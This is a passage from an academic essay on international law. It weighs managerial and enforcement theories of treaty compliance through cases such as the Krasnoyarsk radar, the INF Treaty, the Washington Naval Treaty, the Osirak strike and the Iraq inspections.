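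The Soviet Union then suggested at different times that it might stop construction or point the radar elsewhere instead of dismantling it. The United States rejected these alternatives. Near the end of Reagan's presidency, American officials argued over whether to call the radar a "material breach", a legal term for a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend the treaty. Chayes and Chayes found the quarrel mildly comic, because the administration never seriously considered withdrawing.

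In September 1989, six years after the first complaint, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in a letter to President George H. W. Bush to dismantle the radar, and the Soviet Union acknowledged the breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2018), an American research group that studied the case as a contest between a violator and an enforcer, dates it from 1983 to 1993, so it ended after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

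### Persuasion, pressure and Soviet politics

The talks closely followed the Chayeses' description of jawboning, as the Soviet Union offered one excuse after another and each one failed. The congressional visit badly damaged the Soviet claim about tracking objects in space, but the Soviet Union still admitted nothing for another two years.

During that time the United States made the radar an obstacle to agreements Gorbachev wanted. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes the American message to Moscow that agreements on long-range nuclear weapons and on defense and space would be impossible until the Soviet Union corrected the violation in a way the United States could verify. In its 1990 compliance report, the US government credited its own "uncompromising demand for strict adherence". The government had an obvious reason to think its own policy worked, but the timing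 supports the claim. The United States had signed the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty while the radar was standing, so Soviet leaders may have doubted at first that the radar would block an agreement. By 1989 START was within reach, and American officials were warning that the Senate might not approve it.

Soviet politics also mattered. Gorbachev had made nuclear disarmament an important part of his program, so the threat to withhold START was stronger than it might have been against a leader who did not want the treaty. His arrival alone does not explain why he gave way, since he had already been in power for four years. Podvig and Woolf credit the commission with giving both sides a common understanding of the complaint, and they think the public evidence helped convince the Soviet Union to admit the breach. But they conclude that the outcome of such disputes depends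 mainly on whether the parties are committed to arms control.

Most plausibly, the talks established what the Soviet Union would have to admit, and the prospect of START gave Gorbachev a reason to admit it. This result partly supports each model. Refusing would have harmed the Soviet Union more than giving up the radar, which fits the enforcement model. But the United States imposed no sanction and kept the ABM Treaty in force. The harm would have come from damaging a relationship that the Soviet Union wanted to improve, which largely fits the argument about good standing.

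The concession was also small, because the radar had so little military value. A government that believes a rival's weapons program threatens its survival would give up much more by calling off a strike.

### When the accuser withholds its reasons

Consultation worked poorly in the dispute that ended the INF Treaty. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. In 2013 the United States began complaining to Russia about a new cruise missile, and in 2014 it made the accusation public. The treaty's commission did not hold a formal meeting that could examine the technical details until late 2016. The United States named the missile, the 9M729, only in late 2017 and took another year to describe the alleged violation in public.

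According to Podvig and Woolf, the United States argued that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range of more than 500 kilometers, then deployed it on a mobile launcher. By all indications the evidence was convincing, but the United States shared it only with some of its allies. Russia denied everything and made accusations of its own. The Obama administration apparently wanted an admission before it would discuss a remedy, and Russian leaders were not prepared to give one. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

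Political relations were much worse than in 1989, and Russia had already expressed reservations about the treaty, so better procedure might not have saved it. But the secrecy made denial easy. Everyone could agree on where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood, but the two sides never agreed on the facts about the missile. A government that suspects a rival of a secret weapons program usually lacks agreed facts too, because its evidence comes from intelligence sources it wants to protect. The rival can then truthfully complain that nobody has told it what it is supposed to have done.

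Governments can also agree not to ask each other for explanations. START prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and a new type had to differ substantially from the old ones. In 2007 Russia tested a version of its single-warhead Topol-M that carried several warheads. It declared this version a new type, the RS-24, although the two missiles were essentially identical. The treaty's commission agreed that Russia would paint distinctive markings on the launcher and attach a red box to the missile's container so that inspectors could tell them apart.

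Podvig and Woolf note that this change could count as militarily significant, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. The United States apparently decided for political reasons not to pursue it. The change was therefore never officially declared a violation, although it was more important than the radar of doubtful military use that became the most famous violation in Cold War arms control. The outcome of jawboning depends heavily on which answer the questioners want.

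### Reports to the Security Council

The UN Charter contains its own duty to explain. Article 51 requires a state that uses force in self-defense to report its measures immediately to the Security Council. The article does not specify what the report should contain, and governments usually send a short letter. They invoke self-defense, describe the attack or threat they are responding to, and often assert that their action was necessary and proportionate. They seldom include the intelligence they relied on. Researchers at Harvard Law School have catalogued several hundred of these letters.

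In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state's failure to report to the Security Council may be one sign that the state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defense. The United States had sent no report. The ruling gives governments a reason to report their use of force, but little reason to be candid.

The letters to the Security Council resemble the first answer in jawboning, but usually no one asks a follow-up question. The Charter does not require anyone to examine a letter, ask for evidence or issue a finding. The Council may discuss the letter, ignore it or move on to another crisis. By contrast, the Standing Consultative Commission could return to the Krasnoyarsk radar year after year because the two governments kept meeting.

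Governments also send the letters after using force, when they can no longer choose whether to comply. The duty to report can therefore restrain governments only if officials anticipate it while they are still deciding. The letters cannot show how often this happens, because a government that drops its plan has nothing to report. In the political science dissertation *In the Court of World Opinion*, Appel (2012) makes the same criticism of legal research that studies only cases in which states used force.

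### Whether having to justify force restrains it

Ian Johnstone, an international lawyer, argues that the expectation of having to defend their decisions publicly restrains governments. In his account, a state that wants support at the UN for an attack has to give reasons beyond its own interest that other governments, international officials and lawyers could accept. These audiences share enough training and experience to distinguish a good legal argument from a poor one. This limits even an insincere government, because some policies are very hard to defend in such terms and because others will quote its arguments back to it later.

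Hughes (2020), in *How States Persuade*, accepts that argument is important but objects to treating it only as a way of inducing compliance. The accused state also answers its critics, or presents its legal case before they have organized theirs, and if it persuades enough of them, the law may change. A duty to give reasons can therefore widen the exceptions to the prohibition on force. In 2003, for example, India's foreign minister claimed that his country had "a much better case" for pre-emptive action against Pakistan than the United States had in Iraq.

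Johnstone's argument and Hughes's objection can both be right, depending on the audience. If other governments judge a justification on its legal merits, an attacker with a weak one loses support. Appel found some evidence that they do. He studied international crises from 1946 to 2005 and coded whether the law gave each side a right to use force. Leaders were less likely to escalate to large-scale force when the law prohibited it than when they had a right of self-defense, and international organizations were more likely to support states that had that right.

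Appel explains this through the reactions of third parties. The law clearly distinguishes aggression from self-defense, and third parties tend to support the state that is acting legally. That support makes the state's threat to fight back more credible, which makes an illegal attack on it less attractive.

A right of self-defense usually exists because the other side has attacked, and a state under attack has many other reasons to fight, so the effect of the legal right is hard to isolate. Appel used control variables and compared closely matched cases to reduce this problem, but a statistical study can't remove it entirely. His results also concern large-scale force, so they are a less direct guide to a single raid on a reactor. They make it more plausible that reasons matter before an attack, but they don't show that the need to give reasons has stopped a preventive strike.

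### Approval case by case

Governments do not always judge an attack by the general rules. In April 2017 the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airfield after evidence emerged that Syria's government had used chemical weapons again. Syria had not consented, the Security Council had not authorized the attack, and the United States was not defending itself. The United States listed particular facts that in its view justified the attack, without offering a new interpretation of self-defense. Other states overwhelmingly supported the attack, also without appealing to a general rule.

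Most legal commentators called the strike unlawful. Hakimi (2018), in *The Jus ad Bellum's Regulatory Form*, replies that they looked only at the general standards of the *jus ad bellum*, the law on when states may use force. States that lack a good case under those standards sometimes ask the Security Council to condone a specific operation without formally authorizing it, perhaps in a press release or a statement by the Council's president. Hakimi calls this informal regulation. Such a statement leaves the general rule unchanged, but it makes the operation easier to defend and harder to challenge. She compares it to a jury's decision to acquit a defendant in spite of the law, which has legal force because the jury made it but sets no rule for later cases.

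Like the managerial model, Hakimi's account takes seriously what governments accept in practice and regards discussion among them as part of how the law works. It also describes something very like the red box on the RS-24, where the right body agreed to overlook a departure from the rule.

The prospect of approval afterward might lead a government considering a preventive strike to limit the attack to a target and scale that others would tolerate, or it might encourage the government to attack first and seek forgiveness later. The government also cannot avoid the veto by seeking informal approval, because statements of this kind need the agreement of all fifteen members of the Council, so any one of them can block approval.

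Joyner (2008), in *Jus ad Bellum in the Age of WMD Proliferation*, would go further and give up the claim that these rules are binding law. He wrote after American policy had moved from diplomacy toward force to stop the spread of weapons, and after UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had warned that claims to a right of pre-emptive attack threatened the principles on which peace had rested since 1945. A UN panel answered in 2004 that the law needed no change, because a state with good arguments and good evidence for preventive action could take them to the Security Council. Joyner thought this answer complacent, since the Council had never worked as a forum for authorizing such attacks.

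He proposed that states keep the rules on force as politically persuasive norms that are not legally binding. This would protect the rest of international law from association with rules that powerful states no longer respect, and he expected the non-binding norms to influence governments almost as much as the present law does. He called the change a tactical retreat that states could reverse once international institutions were stronger.

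A follower of the Chayeses might conclude that legal form is dispensable if argument secures compliance and sanctions do not. Chayes and Chayes pointed to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was not legally binding but whose promises on human rights helped to inspire the movements that brought down governments in Eastern Europe. However, those promises worked over more than a decade, through citizens who could keep repeating them to their rulers, whereas a decision to attack may take a few days and involve a dozen officials.

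Their missile defense example counts against Joyner's view. If other governments react more strongly to a system built in breach of a treaty than to the same system built lawfully, binding status adds something that political disapproval does not. Appel's explanation also counts against it, because outsiders who use a bright line to decide whom to support would find that decision harder if the line were only advice. Joyner is probably right that repeated open violation damages the law. But his remedy would remove the embarrassment of flouting a legal duty, which is the only pressure left at the last step of jawboning.

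### Surprise, irreversible acts and the veto

A government that plans a surprise attack cannot let others question it beforehand, because the target, once warned, could move equipment, strengthen its air defenses or attack first. Six years of talks over the radar at Krasnoyarsk were tolerable because the radar was unfinished and nobody's safety depended on a quick answer.

The government can instead ask the Security Council to question the target, as the UN panel recommended. This tests the evidence and gives the target a chance to explain. But it also warns the target, and a refusal by the Council would leave the government in a worse legal position than if it had never asked. Private consultation with allies carries less risk. Allies can keep a secret, demand reasons and refuse the use of their bases or airspace, so they are the audience most likely to affect a decision in time. But they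 are also likely to share the government's fears, so they may not question it closely.

Nobody can undo an attack, so arguing about it afterward can influence only later decisions. A government that may need to strike again has to consider whether its first justification persuaded anyone, and other governments will judge from the reaction what consequences they would face for a similar attack.

The veto may be less of an obstacle than it seems. A permanent member can prevent the Security Council from condemning its attack or an ally's, but it cannot stop other governments from asking questions, rejecting the answers in public and adjusting their own policies. The Standing Consultative Commission could not condemn anyone either, because the Soviet Union, one of its two members, could have blocked any finding. The radar came down because the United States could withhold a treaty that Gorbachev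 wanted. Stopping a permanent member's strike would likewise depend on whether a state that objects can withhold something the attacker wants as badly, and can make that known before the aircraft take off.

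## The objection that demanding rules need enforcement

The Soviet Union gave up its radar at Krasnoyarsk once the disadvantages of keeping it would have outweighed the benefits, as supporters of the enforcement model would expect. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) used that model to criticize the evidence for the managerial one. They accepted that states generally keep their treaties and that enforcement plays little part in most of them. But they argued that this record reflects the kind of treaties states choose to sign, so it cannot show that more demanding treaties would work without enforcement.

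### Why good compliance may prove little

Downs and colleagues illustrated the problem by imagining a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a rival district that kept its funding. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not considered that her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler.

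Governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect the parties to keep breaking, so existing treaties tend to be ones that states find easy to keep. Because of this selection effect, high compliance might mean that states would keep any treaty without enforcement, or only that they avoid treaties that would need it.

Chayes and Chayes had noticed this kind of selection themselves. They wrote in 1993 that essential parties may refuse strict rules if they doubt that others will comply, and that negotiators may then settle for a looser agreement. They thought a loose agreement could be the start of more serious action, but they did not ask how this selection affected the compliance record.

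To correct for selection, researchers have to know how difficult each treaty is to keep. Downs and colleagues proposed measuring a treaty's depth of cooperation, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that halves tariffs is shallow, for example, if governments were about to halve them anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so researchers have to estimate it from conditions at the time of signing or from the trend in earlier years. Downs and colleagues admitted that both estimates are crude.

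### The tariff model

A model of two trading states shows why deeper treaties need stronger punishment. Each government gains politically by protecting its own industries but suffers from the other's tariffs. Without a treaty, both set tariffs of 100 percent. Both are better off if they cut their tariffs by the same moderate amount, but they face a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by cheating and keeping its own tariff high whether or not the other cuts.

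The governments face this choice repeatedly, so each can punish cheating by abandoning the treaty for a set number of periods, during which both governments raise their tariffs again. A government keeps the treaty if it would lose more during the punishment than it would gain by cheating. Because the gain comes before the loss, the comparison depends on the discount factor, the weight a government gives to the next period relative to the present one. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent.

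With these assumptions, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs two periods of punishment. Longer punishments support deeper cuts, but even if a single violation ended the treaty forever, the governments could sustain a cut of at most 37.19 percent. With any deeper cut, a government would gain more by cheating now than it would lose from the treaty's permanent collapse.

The limit exists because deeper tariff cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits. A government loses very little by setting its tariff slightly below the level it prefers, but it benefits directly when the other government cuts. In the version of the model in the article's appendix, doubling the cut quadruples the temptation but at first only about doubles the benefits.

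The 37.19 percent figure comes from the assumptions and is not an estimate of how far real governments can cut tariffs. The more useful, general result is that a punishment must outweigh the violator's gain to deter a violation. That gain may be larger than the victim's loss, so a punishment that seems fair may be too weak. The punishment does not have to come from a court or an international organization. Downs and colleagues suspected that the most effective enforcement would be decentralized, like the measures the United States has taken on its own to enforce fishing and wildlife agreements.

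### How demanding the treaties have been

Strongly enforced treaties are too rare for a simple comparison with the rest, so Downs and colleagues checked whether treaties without enforcement were shallow, beginning with American arms control. SALT I and SALT II both required the United States and the Soviet Union to change their plans very little. SALT I froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had started. SALT II, signed in 1979, required large reductions in launchers, but each side could still increase its total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent.

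Later treaties fit the argument less well. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and a 1990 treaty greatly reduced conventional forces in Europe. START cut long-range delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by about 40 percent. None of the three contained enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues conceded that there was "no easy answer" to these cases and were inclined to count them as deep agreements with little enforcement. But they doubted that the treaties were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet system that would have gone on building weapons no longer existed. They wrote that nobody would measure NATO's achievement by comparing Germany's behavior during and after the Second World War.

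This reply is reasonable for START, since most of the reductions took place after the Soviet Union dissolved. It is weaker for the INF Treaty, which the Soviet government signed in 1987 and carried out before it fell. The reply could also make the argument impossible to refute, because whenever states keep a deep treaty without enforcement, a critic can say that they must have wanted to comply and that the treaty was therefore shallow.

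Downs and colleagues made a similar argument about the Montreal Protocol. Most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification, and economists they cited thought the treaty largely recorded reductions that producers were already prepared to make.

Trade provides better evidence for the objection, because governments there strengthened enforcement as they took on deeper commitments. Under GATT, a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and the parties used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization (WTO) was created as part of a much more demanding agreement. If an offender neither changes its policy nor pays compensation, the WTO automatically authorizes retaliation unless its members unanimously object.

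Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reported the same pattern in fifty environmental agreements signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, ten referred explicitly to sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement, and five were too vague to classify. He and his colleagues scored each agreement for depth and enforcement and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two scores.

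The correlation is high, but its meaning is uncertain. The researchers measured depth by how much states' behavior had changed since they signed, so a demanding treaty that everyone ignored would count as shallow. Enforcement may have caused the changes, or governments may have added penalties to the treaties they already took most seriously. Downs concluded only that governments usually attach enforcement provisions to deep agreements, whether or not doing so is wise.

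### The Washington Naval Treaty

Downs and colleagues also asked why states had broken agreements they did sign, since selection should distort the record of violations less than the record of treaties. Their main example from arms control is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of the leading naval powers. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian *Gorizia* were each about 20 percent larger than announced. Robert Kaufman, who studied arms control before the nuclear age, found that Japan broke the rules "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely".

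Unclear language explains some of the compliance problems. For example, the treaty restricted fortifications on Pacific islands but did not define "naval base" or "fortification". But unclear language does not explain why a navy would understate the size of a cruiser by a fifth. Nor does a lack of capacity, since a state that can build heavy cruisers can also build smaller ones.

Two of the examples are weaker than they appear. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came closer to 36,000 tons than to the limit of 33,000, but the United States relied on a clause that allowed up to 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. Chayes and Chayes had this sort of disputed reading in mind. The Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

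According to Kaufman, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about. Downs and colleagues accepted that more transparency would have helped, but mainly by provoking a reaction. Coe and Vaynman thought more highly of the limits on large warships, which governments could check through espionage. Both judgments may be right if spies could count battleships more easily than they could determine the tonnage of cruisers.

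Downs and colleagues found deliberate breaches in other fields. GATT members restricted imports to please domestic producers. Rich states could have afforded to monitor their catches, but they often broke the rules of eleven international fisheries commissions because they expected others to overfish. The Gothenburg study later found that capable states similarly missed clear pollution targets.

Downs added that even ambiguity and limited capacity can result from choice, since negotiators may leave a term vague on purpose and governments decide how much to spend on carrying out a treaty. In such cases, technical help does not address the underlying cause of noncompliance. States that see noncompliance bring in money may also feel less urgency to comply.

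### The oil-tanker rules

Both sides cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers as evidence. Tankers carried seawater as ballast, which mixed with leftover oil and went back into the sea. From 1954 an international treaty limited how much oil a ship could discharge on a voyage, but nobody could easily monitor a captain at sea, and ships discharged at least three times the legal limit. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which kept the water away from the oil. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive.

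Chayes and Chayes attributed compliance with the tanker rule to its design and the politics behind it. Shipping authorities can easily check whether a tanker has separate tanks, and a tanker that has them can hardly pollute in the old way. Governments adopted the rule after environmental groups had gained strength and the major oil companies had stopped siding with the shipping industry.

Downs and colleagues attributed compliance to the penalty. Authorities could bar a tanker without the required certificate from doing business, or detain it in port. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine.

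The two explanations are compatible. The threat of detention worked because the violation was easy to see, and seeing it would have mattered less if the ship could have sailed anyway. The case shows that enforcement was relevant, but not that punishment mattered more than a well-designed rule.

The tanker equipment rule is a poor guide to preventing attacks. Owners had to install the required tanks before trading, and any port could hold a ship that lacked them. No authority can inspect a powerful state's bombers and ground them until they are certified.

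### What the managerial side can reply

Part of the dispute is about what "enforcement" means. Lawyers such as the Chayeses usually meant formal sanctions when they criticized it. Downs counted any expected loss that offsets the gain from a breach, including a withheld loan, exclusion from other agreements or a damaged reputation. By his definition, much of what the Chayeses called jawboning was enforcement.

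Chayes and Chayes also made an exception for egregious breaches and reported cases in which coercion had worked. In one, Japan agreed to a temporary moratorium on whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions, after years of appeals in the International Whaling Commission had failed. Downs and colleagues therefore simplified the theory when they called its prescriptions "unqualified".

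The Chayeses' strongest reply is that sanctions are rare, seldom work and have doubtful legitimacy. Downs answered the point about rarity by noting that governments do not have to carry out a threat that works, so rare sanctions could mean either that enforcement is irrelevant or that it is very effective. This is correct, but it means the rarity of sanctions supports neither side. Downs's answer also leaves open whether sanctions are legitimate.

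A state that enforces a rule on its own may break other rules in doing so. Section 301 of US trade law lets the government sanction states it considers to have violated trade agreements. Between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to GATT. Downs and colleagues cited scholars who thought this pressure had helped produce the WTO's stronger procedures. Chayes and Chayes thought any gain in compliance had to be weighed against the damage done by bypassing the agreed way of settling disputes, and noted that many critics considered Section 301 itself a violation of GATT. A state that bombs a reactor to enforce a ban on nuclear weapons is open to the same criticism, and the stakes are far higher.

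### Combining the two methods in the European Union

Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, argued that assistance and enforcement work best together. The European Union (EU) first helps member states comply by giving them money to adjust to its rules, allowing new members extra time and issuing guidelines where the law is unclear. If a state still breaks the law, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, bargains with it and can then take it to the European Court of Justice, with sanctions as the last resort.

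Tallberg found that states violated rules mainly because they wanted to avoid burdensome changes or lacked the legislative and administrative capacity to make them. The ladder addresses both causes, and he considered it so effective that violations, once detected, were usually temporary. Evidence from trade, environmental and human rights agreements was similar. Where governments had added or improved enforcement, the existing managerial methods also worked better.

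Later research suggests caution about the EU's record. Koenig and Maeder (2014) suggest that the Commission avoids cases it cannot or will not enforce, which might explain why it almost always wins in court. Selection can therefore make enforcement look good too. Börzel (2009) found that administrative capacity helps states avoid involuntary breaches, while power helps them withstand long proceedings. Sedelmeier (2009) describes the states that joined in 2004 as another puzzle, because both schools would predict serious problems with their compliance.

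The EU also has independent institutions that bring and judge cases. Its members may sue one another but very rarely do, partly because they fear retaliation and diplomatic trouble. The UN Charter leaves the response to an unlawful attack largely to governments, and five of them can veto action by the Security Council. If powerful states can hold out against the European Commission, they should find it even easier to resist the Security Council.

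### How demanding the ban on force is

The depth of the prohibition on force varies between states and over time. It requires no change in behavior from most governments. But for a government that believes a rival will soon have a nuclear weapon, and that an air strike could prevent it, the prohibition may be more demanding than any of its other treaty obligations.

Downs and colleagues' explanation for GATT's weak penalties may also help explain why governments have not enforced the ban on force more reliably. In their account, political leaders knew that they would sometimes badly want to protect an industry, but could not predict when. They therefore preferred penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when it mattered most. A government that can imagine needing to attack someone one day has a similar reason to avoid automatic punishment for attackers.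 The veto protects the permanent members of the Security Council from such punishment, though they may have first demanded the veto for other reasons.

Punishing aggression also benefits many states that do not contribute to it. Downs noted that when states cannot exclude a violator from the benefits of cooperation, each state's incentive to punish falls as the number of members rises. This matters for the Charter because almost every state is a party to it.

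Preventive strikes further complicate the objection because they could themselves count as enforcement. Downs observed that political economists treat any sufficiently costly response as a punishment and rarely ask whether it is legal. On that view, a threat to bomb a secret reactor helps enforce the ban on nuclear weapons, even though carrying out the threat would probably violate the ban on force. The enforcement model offers no way to decide which of the two rules matters more.

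When violations are hard to observe, states will punish some innocent parties, which may set off a chain of retaliation. Downs therefore recommended that when information is poor, states require more evidence before punishing anyone. He acknowledged that politicians find this difficult, because their opponents can accuse them of ignoring violations.

### When the attacker fears for its survival

A simple repeated game shows how punishment can fail to prevent a strike. It is an invented illustration, not a published model. Suppose that a government gains G once by attacking, and that other states then make it lose L in every later period. Let d be the weight it gives to the next period, as in the tariff model. From the government's present point of view, the first loss counts as L × d, the second as L × d², and so on. These losses add up to L × d/(1 − d), so the government holds back if

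G ≤ L × d/(1 − d)

If L is 10 and d is 0.95, the right side is 190, so a gain of 150 is too small to justify an attack.

Even in this favorable case, the punishing states would have to keep up sanctions for a long time to deter a large gain. If they stopped after ten periods, they could deter only gains of up to about 76. To deter a gain of 150, they would have to continue for 31 periods. If a period is a year, politicians would have to keep the sanctions in place for a generation.

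A successful attack may also remove the threat of punishment. The attacker might become so dominant that other states no longer dare to punish it, or those states might decide they need its help. If there is a 30 percent chance of this, the expected punishment falls to 0.7 × 190, or 133, and the government attacks. It would attack at any chance above about 21 percent.

Deterrence weakens further when a government expects to be destroyed unless it strikes, because it then gives less weight to later periods. With L at 10, a gain of 150 can no longer be deterred once d falls below about 0.94. If d falls to 0.8, the limit drops to 40, and other states would have to raise L to 37.5 to deter the same gain.

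| Situation (L = 10) | Largest gain that punishment deters | Is a gain of 150 deterred? |
|---|---|---|
| Endless punishment, d = 0.95 | 190 | Yes |
| Punishment stops after ten periods, d = 0.95 | 76 | No |
| 30 percent chance of immunity, d = 0.95 | 133 | No |
| Government fears for its future, d = 0.8 | 40 | No |

One could object that a strike that saves the state also gives it a longer future in which to suffer the punishment, so d should rise again after the attack. But the state's survival is then part of what it gains by attacking. Suppose each future period is worth 20 to the state and punishment takes away 10. If the state strikes and succeeds, it keeps 10 per period with d at 0.95, which is worth 190. If it holds back, it keeps the full 20 with d at 0.8, which is worth only 80. It still attacks, and the punishment would have to take away about 16 of the 20 to prevent this.

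Enforcement therefore also weakens at the highest stakes, where the managerial model has the most trouble. Sanctions and the loss of good standing both threaten a government's future, so they have less effect on a government that doubts it will survive. A heavier threat may backfire if the government takes it as further proof that other states want to destroy it. An ally's promise of protection could work better. If the government believed the promise and this raised d from 0.8 to 0.94, the original punishment would again deter a gain of 150.

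## Inspections and attacks in Iraq and Iran

Israel described both the Iraqi reactor it bombed in 1981 and the Iranian enrichment plants it bombed in 2025 as threats to its survival. The prospect of later punishment is least likely to restrain a government facing such a threat. The IAEA was inspecting each country when Israel attacked, and UN inspectors worked in Iraq until two days before the American-led invasion of 2003. In all three cases, a government chose force while other states were still using the managerial model's tools on the target country.

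### Osirak

Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France in the 1970s and built it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the NPT, so the IAEA inspected the site, and in January 1981 its inspectors accounted for all the fuel. They could not predict what Iraq would do once the reactor was running. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium, either between inspections or after leaving the treaty, which requires only three months' notice.

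Israel was a member of the IAEA and could raise the matter there, but it had not joined the NPT and did not let the agency inspect its own reactor at Dimona. It mostly tried, without success, to persuade France to drop the project. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Iraqi reactor. The government said the reactor was about to start up and that bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin also faced an election three weeks later and doubted that his opponent would order the attack.

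Israel claimed anticipatory self-defense. On 19 June all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. They condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, declared that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. Israel paid nothing and kept Dimona closed to inspectors. The Council imposed no sanctions, and the United States only held back some fighter aircraft for about two months. Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* (2025) notes that Begin called the attack "a precedent for every future government in Israel".

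Iraq stayed in the NPT after Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, and inspections continued, but other governments learned less from them. Osirak had been easy to find and destroy because Iraq built it in the open. During the 1980s Iraq instead built a secret program to enrich uranium, with some of the work at Tuwaitha, where inspectors visited regularly. Outsiders discovered the program's scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. Supporters of the strike take this as evidence that safeguards could not have contained Iraq. Critics reply that the bombing persuaded Iraq to spend more on a weapon and to hide the work. Historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb.

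### Disarming Iraq under threat

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons program and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometers. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Trade sanctions would remain until the inspectors were satisfied.

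Chayes and Chayes cited these inspections as a success, and much of the work resembled jawboning. Iraq at first denied making biological weapons. Inspectors learned that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and they kept asking where the rest had gone. Iraq offered one explanation after another until, in July 1995, it admitted producing biological agents. It released many more documents the next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

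But the Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country, and it backed them with sanctions and the threat of further bombing. The inspections' success is therefore better evidence for combining management with enforcement, as Tallberg recommended for the European Union, than for management alone.

The combination broke down in 1998. In February UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and negotiated access to Saddam's palaces while American and British forces gathered in the Gulf. In November President Clinton called off an air attack at the last moment because Iraq promised to resume cooperating. On 15 December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had not kept the promise. The next day the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. They justified the attack by citing Iraq's violations of the Security Council's resolutions, though the Council had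 not authorized it.

The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM teams to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. The reports supported the fear that, according to Coe and Vaynman, had made Iraq obstruct inspections.

### The 2003 invasion

In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and offered it a final opportunity to comply. Under threat of invasion, Iraq readmitted inspectors that month. Over the next four months they carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles. They did find missiles that exceeded the range limit, and Iraq began destroying them under supervision.

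On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons program in Iraq. Hans Blix, who led the chemical, biological and missile inspections, said the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. Iraq had not accounted for all the chemical and biological agents it once possessed. It said it had destroyed them in 1991, but it had kept few records to prove it.

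The US government treated the missing material as hidden weapons. It also wanted to remove Saddam, and it had already sent a large army to the region, where the troops could not easily wait through the summer. President Bush often spoke of acting before a threat fully formed, which is an argument for a preventive strike. But his government's letter to the Security Council made the narrower claim that Iraq's breach had revived the Council's 1990 authorization to use force over Kuwait. The United States and its allies had sought a new resolution but dropped it when they could not get the votes. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

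The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, then searched the country. In 2004 it reported that it had found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles, and that Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical weapons in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam hoped to restart the programs once sanctions ended and had been reluctant to let Iran know how weak he was.

Inspections and sanctions had therefore disarmed Iraq far more than its enemies believed. They did not prevent the war, because officials in Washington could count almost any result against Iraq. Even a failure to find weapons might mean that Iraq had hidden them well. As in the strike-threshold example, suspicion started too high for a clean report to bring it below the threshold. The four years without inspectors after the 1998 bombing had probably added to that suspicion.

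### The Iran deal and its dispute procedure

Iran's nuclear deal of July 2015 included some of the most elaborate consultation arrangements in arms control. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and to give inspectors wider access. In return, the United States, the EU and the Security Council lifted sanctions. A joint commission managed the agreement, with one member each from Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU.

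A party that suspected a breach first complained to the joint commission, which had 15 days to settle the matter. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days, and a three-member panel could give a non-binding opinion, which the commission had five days to consider. A party that was still dissatisfied could go to the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore restore sanctions by using its veto, which normally allows a member to block them. Refusals of access had a separate timetable of at most 24 days. Five of the commission's eight members could require Iran to open a site, and the Western governments and the EU together had exactly five votes.

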